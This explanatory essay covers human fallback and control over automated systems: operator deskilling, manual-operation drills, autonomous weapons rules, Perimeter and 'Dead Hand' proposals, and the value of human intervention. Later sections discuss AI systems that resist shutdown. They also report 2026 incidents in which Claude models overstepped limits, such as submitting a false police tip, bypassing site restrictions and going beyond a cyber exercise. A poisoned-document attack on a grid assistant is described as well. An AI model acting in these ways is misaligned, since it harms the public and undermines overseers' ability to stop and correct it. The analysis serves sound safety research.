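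Newer studies of AI suggest that some skills can fade within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This was not a randomised trial of skill loss, so a change in the doctors' patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

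Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues let some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one, then 17% lower in an exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant didn't finish the work significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

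These results support Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators more directly than her worry about the current one. New operators who always work with AI may never develop the skills that experienced operators may partly lose. The Turkish experiment also suggests that the tool's design matters, since an assistant that makes operators work out part of the answer could keep them in practice.

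None of this research measures how well a grid or chemical-plant crew would cope after years of working with AI. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (2026). The operators regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. A survey of 15 people can't establish whether those worries are justified.

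### Authority without control

A company's procedures can give operators full authority over an AI system long after they have lost the ability to exercise that authority. For their survey *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), researchers at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 226 publications on the security of AI in critical infrastructure. They conclude that authority on paper may not give people effective control during an incident. Operators may trust the AI too much to question it. The AI may pursue a goal its owners did not intend, perhaps only in conditions absent from its training, or it may act faster than anyone can check.

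They illustrate this with an imaginary grid company whose AI assistant consults manuals and past incident reports. An attacker alters one of those documents, and the assistant recommends a switching operation that is dangerous but looks routine. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. The operator was entitled to refuse, but had no practical way to tell this recommendation from the others.

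Thapa and colleagues propose judging safeguards by the time between the start of unsafe behaviour and its containment, instead of by how accurately they detect it. That time has several parts:

T = detecting + confirming + understanding + approving + acting + checking

People have effective control only if T is shorter than the time until serious harm. At Three Mile Island, closing the backup valve took moments, but realizing that it needed closing took more than two hours. Facebook's engineers spent much of their time getting to equipment they could act on. Better displays might have saved the reactor, whereas Facebook would have benefited more from a separate emergency network. A company that measures only how quickly its stop button works could miss the step that takes longest.

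The survey describes how control can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. Only 40 of the publications dealt with control, and many of the practical constraints came from policy and industry documents. Thapa and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what people have published rather than what has happened.

Manual fallback also has to work when the automation is working against the operators, not just when it is absent. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on US officials' interviews with the Ukrainian companies, advises that emergency plans should assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. The Ukrainian operators had to take their control system offline before crews could rely on the breakers staying closed. An AI controller that pursues the wrong goal would pose the same problem, because people would need to disconnect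 it before their corrections could last.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

One proposal from the AI-safety community would require companies to prove that they have a manual fallback. The test is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. A company would have to measure how long its staff take to gain safe manual control, how many errors they make without AI, and what share of them have done a drill with the AI off.

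In the proposal's example of a petrochemical unit, the plant would define in advance what should make operators limit the AI to giving advice or switch it off, such as corrupted sensor data, oscillations after its adjustments, or advice that conflicts with what operators can see. The operator at the console could do this without asking a distant AI team, and the shift supervisor would decide how long to leave the AI off. Staff would have a target, perhaps 30 minutes, for holding the unit steady within its limits. The AI would return only after engineers had found the cause of the problem. At first it would only give advice, while people continued to run the unit and compared its suggestions with their own choices.

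An accompanying hypothetical exercise describes a distillation column that AI has helped to run for three years. The AI starts to push the column too hard, and the operators switch the AI off. They expect to steady the column in 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer, because the display that summarised the column's safety margins is gone and a junior operator has never run the column without the AI. No plant has reported these results, so they illustrate what a drill might reveal but are not evidence of skill loss.

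The 72-hour length is useful because a crew can often improvise for one shift, but three days require several crews. A company may fail the test because it has too few operators, even if all of them are skilled. If AI lets four operators do the work of five and the owner has dismissed the fifth, switching off the AI leaves every shift one person short. A 72-hour test would reveal that shortage, which a one-hour demonstration might miss.

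Switching off only the AI would be too easy a test for some emergencies. Ukraine's operators also lost telephones and backup power, and Facebook's engineers lost their repair tools. A realistic drill would sometimes disable equipment the fallback depends on, without telling staff in advance which equipment. One success would prove little, because even after ten successful drills in a row, the true chance of failure could be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence.

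Drills carry risks. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test, and a plant that people run by hand may waste material or shut down automatically more often. Nobody has yet published a comparison of these drawbacks with the benefits of drills for different industries. Simulators can make the early drills safer. The case for testing on the real system is strongest where a service can't stop safely. It is weaker for a chemical plant, which can usually shut down and lose only production if its operators can't manage without AI.

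The Japanese distillation column that AI has run since 2022 would be a good place to start testing whether people can still take over. The operators who used to set its valves could probably do it again, so a crew hired since then would be a better test.

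## Should weapons keep working when their commanders cannot be reached?

When automation fails at a factory or a power company, staff can often reach the machinery within hours. If a small attack drone loses its radio link 500 metres from a tank, its pilot may have less than 20 seconds to restore the link and no other way to control the drone. The drone can crash, fly on blindly or finish the attack by itself. Nuclear planners similarly worry that an enemy might kill everyone entitled to order retaliation before they could give the order. A jammed drone may only have to finish an attack that a person ordered, whereas an automatic nuclear system might have to start an attack itself.

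### The last few hundred metres

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera that sends video to a pilot, who steers by radio. A jammer drowns out the radio link by transmitting on the same frequencies, and it works best at the end of the flight. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power, then at the drone

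jammer's signal / pilot's signal = (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

A drone 10 km from its pilot and 200 metres from a jammer receives the jammer's signal 2,500 times more strongly than the pilot's. Hills and buildings weaken the pilot's signal further by blocking the line of sight when the drone dives towards the ground.

Terminal guidance lets the drone fly the last stretch alone. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen while the video still works. An onboard computer stores what the object looks like, finds it again in each frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. If the link then fails, the drone keeps flying until it hits something.

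In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that drones that could navigate by themselves hit their targets about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones that relied on a pilot throughout. By her account, an attack that used to take eight or nine drones needed only one or two.

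These are wartime estimates, and nobody flew both types against the same targets under the same jamming. Bondar drew heavily on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom want to sell or promote the technology. The starting figure also varies widely. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. An 80% hit rate would double the results of a unit that already succeeds 40% of the time, which is valuable but much less than the fivefold gain the other figures suggest.

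Hit rates also depend on which flights are counted. Suppose an army launches 100 drones. Forty crash or lose their links before the pilot can mark a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The hit rate is 75% among drones whose pilots marked a target, but 45% among all drones launched. Terminal guidance almost certainly helps, since it solves a problem pilots face every day, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

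Since 2024, Ukraine and Russia have also kept pilots in control by using drones that unreel a thin glass fibre behind them as they fly. Radio jammers can't block the video and commands that travel along the fibre, so the pilot can still turn the drone away at the last moment. The spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. Like New York's trailers, the fibre protects the connection to a person so that a machine doesn't have to replace the person. Jamming therefore justifies letting a drone finish an attack by itself only if the army can also show that a jam-resistant link would be too heavy, too short or too fragile for the job.

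### Following a target and choosing one

A drone that follows a marked tank has to recognise one object from one frame to the next. It can make mistakes, such as switching to a neighbouring vehicle when smoke blocks the view, and it cannot detect that the crew has climbed out to surrender. The pilot gives up the chance to cancel the attack in its last few seconds, but has already decided that this object, in this place, is a target.

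A drone that chooses has to decide which objects are targets at all, and even accurate software can do this badly where targets are rare. Suppose the software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes only 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. It searches an area with one tank for every 99 civilian vehicles. The share of its selections that are really tanks is

(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 99) ≈ 49%

so about half the vehicles it selects are civilian. On a stretch of front where nearly every vehicle belongs to the enemy, the same software would make few such mistakes. Its safety depends on where someone sends it and on whether the place has changed since.

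Better jamming pushes armies from drones that follow a target marked by a pilot towards drones that choose their own targets. If the link fails 300 metres from the target, the pilot has probably already seen and marked it. If a stronger jammer cuts the link 5 km away, the pilot may have seen nothing, so the drone must either give up or pick a target itself. An army could justify either kind of drone by arguing that links break, but the evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns the easier task of following a marked target.

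### What the US directive says about a lost link

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, bases its rules on the same distinction. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The glossary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over the choice of target. The operator may select a particular group, so a drone sent after one column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, but a drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous because a model doesn't count as a group. The directive treats missiles that start looking for a target only after launch as semi-autonomous if operators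 use procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view. This is harder to arrange when the target and the traffic around it are moving.

The previous version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that they would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed. The current version omits that sentence and mentions communications loss only in its definition of a failure, in a list that includes jamming, software errors and decoys. The definition adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so the military may accept some risk of hitting the wrong target.

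The defence department has given up its plain statement about lost links, but this may change less in practice than it seems to. A drone that follows a marked target until its link fails, and then chooses targets itself, has an autonomous mode. Under the 2023 rules, a weapon with such a mode no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous, so it usually needs approval from three senior officials before development and from three before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department now relies on officials to ask whether each weapon would choose its own targets after losing its link.

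A more general rule still requires a weapon that has lost contact to complete its attack within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Suppose a commander sends an approved autonomous drone to search a 5 km square for enemy radars for 30 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after five. The rule doesn't require the drone to stop just because it lost the link, so it can search for another 25 minutes. After that it must stop, because it can't reach an operator. The commander can't call it off during those 25 minutes, even if a ceasefire starts or an ambulance convoy enters the square.

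Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reviewed the changes for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. His review, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), points out that the limit on area is new and concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and place. It also finds that the standard of proof is softer, since testing once had to ensure that a weapon behaves properly and now must "provide sufficient confidence" that it does.

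The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators often cite a requirement for a human in the loop, which has never existed. The definition of an autonomous weapon has stayed essentially the same since 2012 (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over what the term means. This matters because the definition determines which weapons go to senior review. The Pentagon is also trying to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and issued guidance for it two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines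 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Supervising a missile battery

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them. These weapons may defend bases and crewed ships against missiles, aircraft and other objects when threats are too fast or too numerous for people to respond to each one. An operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The use of the Patriot air-defence system, which Scharre cites as a weapon with autonomous modes, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed how difficult that can be.

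On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. A British military inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered many kinds of missile from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were the target, and fired.

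Poor communications contributed here too. The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery and lacked the full picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed, but waiting would have been reckless if the track had been a missile.

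Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was shot down, crews had begun keeping their launchers on standby, which prevented accidental firing and gave them a chance to intervene. When a false ballistic missile track appeared to be heading for the unit's headquarters, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a decision. The crew didn't realise that this removed their chance to intervene, because the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

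Patriot's operators did need automation, because a ballistic missile can leave a crew only seconds to act. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the batteries had engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same campaign, more than 4,000 for every missile. With so many flights, even a low error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties meant that two of the eleven objects Patriot shot at in these incidents, or 18%, were friendly aircraft.

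The board blamed a largely automatic operating method and operators who had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training. More involvement would help most with slow, ambiguous tracks. For a real ballistic missile, the useful human decisions come earlier, when someone chooses which kinds of object the system may fire at automatically and determines whether friendly aircraft are in the area.

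The people in charge of supervised weapons may be further from them now than in 2003. Scharre explains that the 2012 directive required supervised defensive weapons to be in the same place as people, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version allows a networked weapon to defend a base from somewhere else, and supervised weapons to be used on uncrewed vessels without special approval. An operator can still supervise such a weapon through the network, but if jamming cuts the link, nobody is nearby to shut it down by hand.

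Some military writers think resilience calls for fewer automatic systems. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an article that grew out of Pentagon war games, argues that decades of pursuing speed have made US forces brittle. When an Afghan soldier turned on American troops, the damage was local, but someone who hacked the software shared by a drone fleet could turn all the drones against them at once.

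The article recommends teaching troops to navigate, communicate and fight without computers, and retiring older stand-alone equipment more slowly. It accepts that armies must still risk automation where speed is critical. The article's advice does little for a drone pilot, whose skills are useless once the link is lost, but it is a good reason not to make a whole force depend on drones that run the same software.

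### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years without agreeing on binding rules. The latest conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, ended on 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

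The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of these negotiations gave way during the last night. By about 2:00 the promise of a treaty was gone from the draft, which still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the weaker "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same result.

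The states now have until 2028 to produce an outcome, but they have not settled what legal force it will have. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", while admitting that others might view it less favourably. Activists quoted in the article say that drones able to choose and strike targets independently have been used, but not widely. Countries that want a ban could negotiate one outside these talks, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs, but it would not bind the large military powers that refused to join.

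### How Perimeter was meant to work

Soviet planners faced the broken-link problem on a much larger scale. US missiles launched from nearby submarines could have reached Moscow in perhaps ten minutes and killed the country's leaders. Thousands of Soviet missiles might have survived with nobody to order their launch. An enemy who expected that outcome might be tempted to strike first.

The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with former officers and engineers, above all in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and an article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired* the same year. They describe a sequence like this:

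1. In a crisis, senior leaders switched the system on. In ordinary times it lay dormant.
2. Sensors looked for the light, ground shock, radiation and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If it detected explosions, the system checked its communications with the General Staff, the military high command. If they still worked, it left the decision to the people there.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
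5. If the officers acted, special command rockets took off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Perimeter therefore had a human in the loop, since no rockets would fly if the officers did nothing. It is less clear how freely the officers could decide. They had instructions to launch once the conditions were met, and from inside the bunker they could hardly check whether the sensors were right or the General Staff had only lost its telephone lines. They might still have refused, and one person's refusal can be an important check on power, but they had much less control in practice than their formal role suggests.

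The separate conditions made an accidental launch less likely, but by less than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. If, during a crisis, the sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an explosion and the links had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of both would be 1 in 100,000, provided the two were independent. But an accident with a Soviet warhead near a communications centre could set off the sensors and cut the links at the same time, and the crew would see the same signs as in an American attack.

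The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter the United States from attacking. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, told Thompson that it was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might launch on an uncertain radar warning. If Perimeter guaranteed retaliation, the leader could wait to see whether the warning was false. This is perhaps the strongest argument for such a system, because the automation gives people more time to decide.

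In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty. How it works today, and how much its crew can decide, is not public.

### A proposal for an American equivalent

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked on nuclear deterrence for US Air Force institutions, argued in 2019 that the United States needed something comparable. Their article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, appeared on the defence website *War on the Rocks*. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and during the Cold War the president could expect to use part of that time to decide. Lowther and McGiffin's main fear was that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, would leave too little warning for a president to detect an attack, choose a response and issue orders before the command system was destroyed.

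In the 2019 article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a system based on artificial intelligence, with "predetermined response decisions", that could detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct US forces faster than people could. They doubted that it would be enough to rely on retaliating after absorbing an attack, or to prepare to strike first on evidence that one was coming. They expected comparisons with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, and replied that such stories were already becoming real. They argued that an enemy who knew that a fast attack couldn't prevent retaliation would have no reason to attempt one.

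Despite its name, the proposed system differs from Perimeter in what would trigger it. Perimeter waited for explosions on Soviet soil and for the General Staff to fall silent. The proposed system would have to act before incoming missiles destroyed the command network, so it would rely on warnings of an attack, which are often wrong. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers at the US air-defence headquarters and looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false reports of incoming missiles.

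Officers found these errors by looking for evidence from outside the system that had raised the alarm. A machine could also compare several sensors, and would do so faster. But Luke O'Brien opposed Lowther and McGiffin's proposal in a reply in *War on the Rocks* a few weeks later. Other critics pointed out that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test such a system on. Designers would have to rely on simulations, which contain only the errors the designers have thought of. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said publicly that he was as keen as anyone to bring AI into the military, but not into nuclear command.

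A false launch also can't be undone, because a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, can't be recalled once it has left its silo. Most other automatic systems can stay in a safe state while people investigate an alarm. An automatic launch would itself be a catastrophe, and the enemy would probably respond with a real attack.

One way to compare the risks is to let f be the yearly chance that the system starts a nuclear war by mistake, and d the reduction in the yearly chance of an enemy attack because the enemy knows about it. If the two wars would be about equally bad, the system makes people safer only if

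d > f

Suppose an automatic retaliation system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one mistaken war would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. To be worth having, the system would have to reduce the chance of other wars by more than that. A country that could be disarmed by a surprise attack might gain a lot from guaranteed retaliation. The United States gains much less, because its submarines already make a successful surprise attack very unlikely.

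Lowther and McGiffin's supporters can fairly answer that people are a weak safeguard if they have five minutes to decide and see only what the computers show them. But that is also a reason to avoid having to decide so quickly.

### Pledges to keep people in control

Several nuclear powers have promised not to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment together that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law passed the next month made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human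 action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Russia did not join either joint statement.

A promise to keep people in control of the decision would still allow AI to produce the warning they base it on. A government could keep that promise by giving a person five minutes to approve an AI's conclusion, even though that person would not have much effective control. The American wording of 2022 is broader because it covers the information a president receives, but it does not specify which actions are critical.

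Efforts to go further have had mixed results. The first version of a US-led declaration on military AI, in February 2023, included a commitment on nuclear weapons, but the version other countries joined that November left it out. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on human responsibility for military AI, and the United States and China were not among them.

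None of these pledges is a treaty, and checking them would be difficult. An inspector can count missile silos, but a country could switch command software from advising to acting without changing anything visible from outside. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the existing framework for inspections ended with it.

### Keeping a commander alive

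Nuclear powers have spent decades building alternatives to quick automatic retaliation, and most have tried to make sure that some weapons and someone with the authority to use them would survive an attack. The argument that retaliation must be automatic because leaders might be killed overlooks these alternatives and assumes that the only other choice is not to retaliate.

| Arrangement | Who decides after an attack | Main weakness |
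|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | A surviving leader, hours or days later | The order has to reach the submarine |
| Dispersed command posts | A successor or a senior officer | Confusion about who is in charge |
| Delegated authority | An officer acting on earlier instructions | More people can start a nuclear war |
| Perimeter | A small crew in a bunker | The crew can't check what it is told |
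| Automatic response | Nobody at the time | A false alarm can start a war |

Submarines do the most to remove the time pressure. Enemies know where missile silos are, so a president may feel obliged to launch the missiles before an attack destroys them. A submarine in the deep ocean is very hard to find and can stay there for weeks, so the government can wait until it knows what has happened before deciding whether to launch. Better sensors might one day make submarines easier to find, which would reduce this advantage.

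The submarine still needs an order, which is the part of the system that worried Lowther and McGiffin. Redundant equipment can get that order through an attack while leaving the decision to people, and the United States has spread out its commanders and their transmitters for this purpose. From 1961 to 1990, it always had an aircraft in the air carrying a general who could take over if the headquarters on the ground were destroyed. Similar aircraft still stand ready, and others can send orders to submarines by trailing very long aerials. From 1967 to 1991, the United States also had command rockets that could broadcast launch orders from high above the Earth. These were equivalent to the last step of Perimeter, but without the sensors, and people had to record the order and launch the rockets.

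Delegation covers the case in which no successor can be reached. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. This keeps human judgement, but an officer who wrongly believes the government is dead could start a war. Delegation also works better when the officer can wait longer, so it is less dangerous on a submarine than at a missile base under attack.

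Britain combines instructions written in advance with the judgement of a person on board. It keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captains by hand, which is kept in a safe on board. The captain opens it only after concluding that the British government has been destroyed, and reportedly checks several signs first, including whether the BBC is still broadcasting. The contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces and using the captain's own judgement. An automatic system could store the first two instructions, but the last would need a person on the submarine with time to work out what had happened.

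## What is lost when nobody can intervene?

A British submarine captain can still disobey the prime minister's letter of last resort, but an automatic system would carry out whatever instruction it had stored. Staff at waterworks and power stations almost never face a choice like that. If a designer removes them, the service runs as before on most days, so the designer may not notice that nobody can refuse an instruction any more.

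### Four uses of an intervention point

The most familiar use of human intervention is catching errors. On 25 September 2005, staff of a Missouri power company visited the upper reservoir of its Taum Sauk plant, which pumped water uphill at night and released it through turbines by day. They found water pouring over the rim, and operators hurried to shut down the pumps by hand.

On 14 December the reservoir overflowed again while nobody was watching it. According to Rogers, Watkins and colleagues (2010), faulty sensors and supposedly fail-safe backups left the pumps running, and the water scoured away the rock embankment. The last pump shut off automatically, but by then the dam was close to collapse. It gave way where the visitors had seen the overflow in September. The visitors had caught the error by luck, but this did little good because the company went on filling the reservoir for 11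 weeks without a lasting repair.

People can also refuse an unlawful order. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, officers of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and other commanders led them instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a government can't antagonise its police and army too much, because they might disobey or let someone else overthrow it. Replacing soldiers and police with automated forces would remove that restraint.

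An operator may need to stop a system that is working as its designers intended but has the wrong aim. For example, a grid controller designed to minimize lost revenue during a shortage might cut off the same poor districts every time, even if every sensor and calculation was correct. No alarm would sound, so a person would have to judge that the aim was wrong.

Finally, workers can withhold their labour from people in power. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Workers cut off water, gas and electricity in a general strike, officials refused to cooperate, and Kapp gave up after four days. In May 1974, power-station workers in Northern Ireland joined a strike against a government shared by unionists and nationalists, which fell within two weeks. Few people would approve of both strikes, but both would have been weaker if the power stations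 had run without workers.

| Use | What it requires | Does it survive if people only supervise from elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Someone who sees the fault in time | Yes, if the instruments show the fault |
| Refusing an order | A system that needs a person's help to carry it out | Only if the supervisor can actively block the order |
| Stopping a wrong aim | A working way to stop the system | Yes, while the link works |
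| Withholding labour | A system that can't run for long without many people | Hardly, because a few supervisors are easy to replace |

Withholding labour conflicts directly with the resilience argument. A service that keeps running when its staff are ill will also keep running when they strike, so no design can provide this continuity and still let workers stop the service by striking. The other uses are easier to combine with continuity, but only if the designer plans for them.

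### Accidental and deliberate shutdowns

Backups that keep a service running through accidents can also make it harder for its owners to stop. If a service runs at n sites, any one of which could carry the whole load, and accidents shut down each site independently with probability p, the service stops with probability pⁿ. A person who wants to stop it on purpose has to stop every site. If that person succeeds at each site independently with probability q, they stop the service with probability qⁿ.

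With p = 0.05 and q = 0.9, going from one site to three cuts the risk of an accidental stop from one in 20 to about one in 8,000, and a deliberate stop still works 73% of the time. Going from three sites to 20 adds very little protection against accidents, because the risk was already tiny, but it reduces the chance that a deliberate stop works to 12%.

A single command that reached every site at once would bring the figure back up to 90%. But making a deliberate stop easier tends to make accidental and malicious ones easier too. With such a command, a mistake could make every site fail at once, as Facebook's data centres did in 2021, and an intruder could use it to cause the same failure.

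*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, accepts that switching off an AI model on known hardware is often practical and effective. It works if people identify the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and can stop that equipment without creating a greater hazard. If a hospital depends on the system, the system's owner may have the legal authority and the server-room key needed to shut it down, but no acceptable way to keep the hospital running without it. A backup that can do the essential work without the faulty system makes a shutdown safer, while extra copies of the faulty system only make it harder to stop.

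AI companies already spread their systems over many machines. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the companies could turn off individual servers, but no single switch would shut down a whole system, and researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a more basic obstacle: authorities can't shut down AI hardware unless they know where it is.

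When nobody can intervene, the remaining options are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND think-tank paper, examines three: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, and deploying specialised AI against the rogue system. The internet's many cables and built-in redundancy could make it practically impossible to disconnect, according to 112.ua's news summary, *How to kill a rogue AI*. The same redundancy keeps messages moving when a ship's anchor cuts a cable. A nuclear explosion can't target only the rogue system's electronics. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, and a deliberate attack on electronics could black out the hospitals and waterworks it was meant to protect.

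A learning system could come to resist being stopped even if no engineer intended it. If its training rewards hours of uninterrupted service, an hour lost to a deliberate stop lowers the score as much as an hour lost to a storm, so training may favour behaviour that makes both less likely. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not resist intervention.

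### Unintended actions in 2026

AI systems already take actions that their owners would have stopped. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which the AI company's Claude models did things on real websites that nobody intended, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than incidents it had reported in July and September.

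On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). It reached a site that collects information about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Anthropic could have stopped the model at any moment, but being able to stop a model doesn't help when people discover its action long afterwards. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which should prevent a repeat.

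The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of those runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The conditions were also unusual, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use, and an even poorer guide to how an AI would run a power station.

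### Why a hostile AI would still need people

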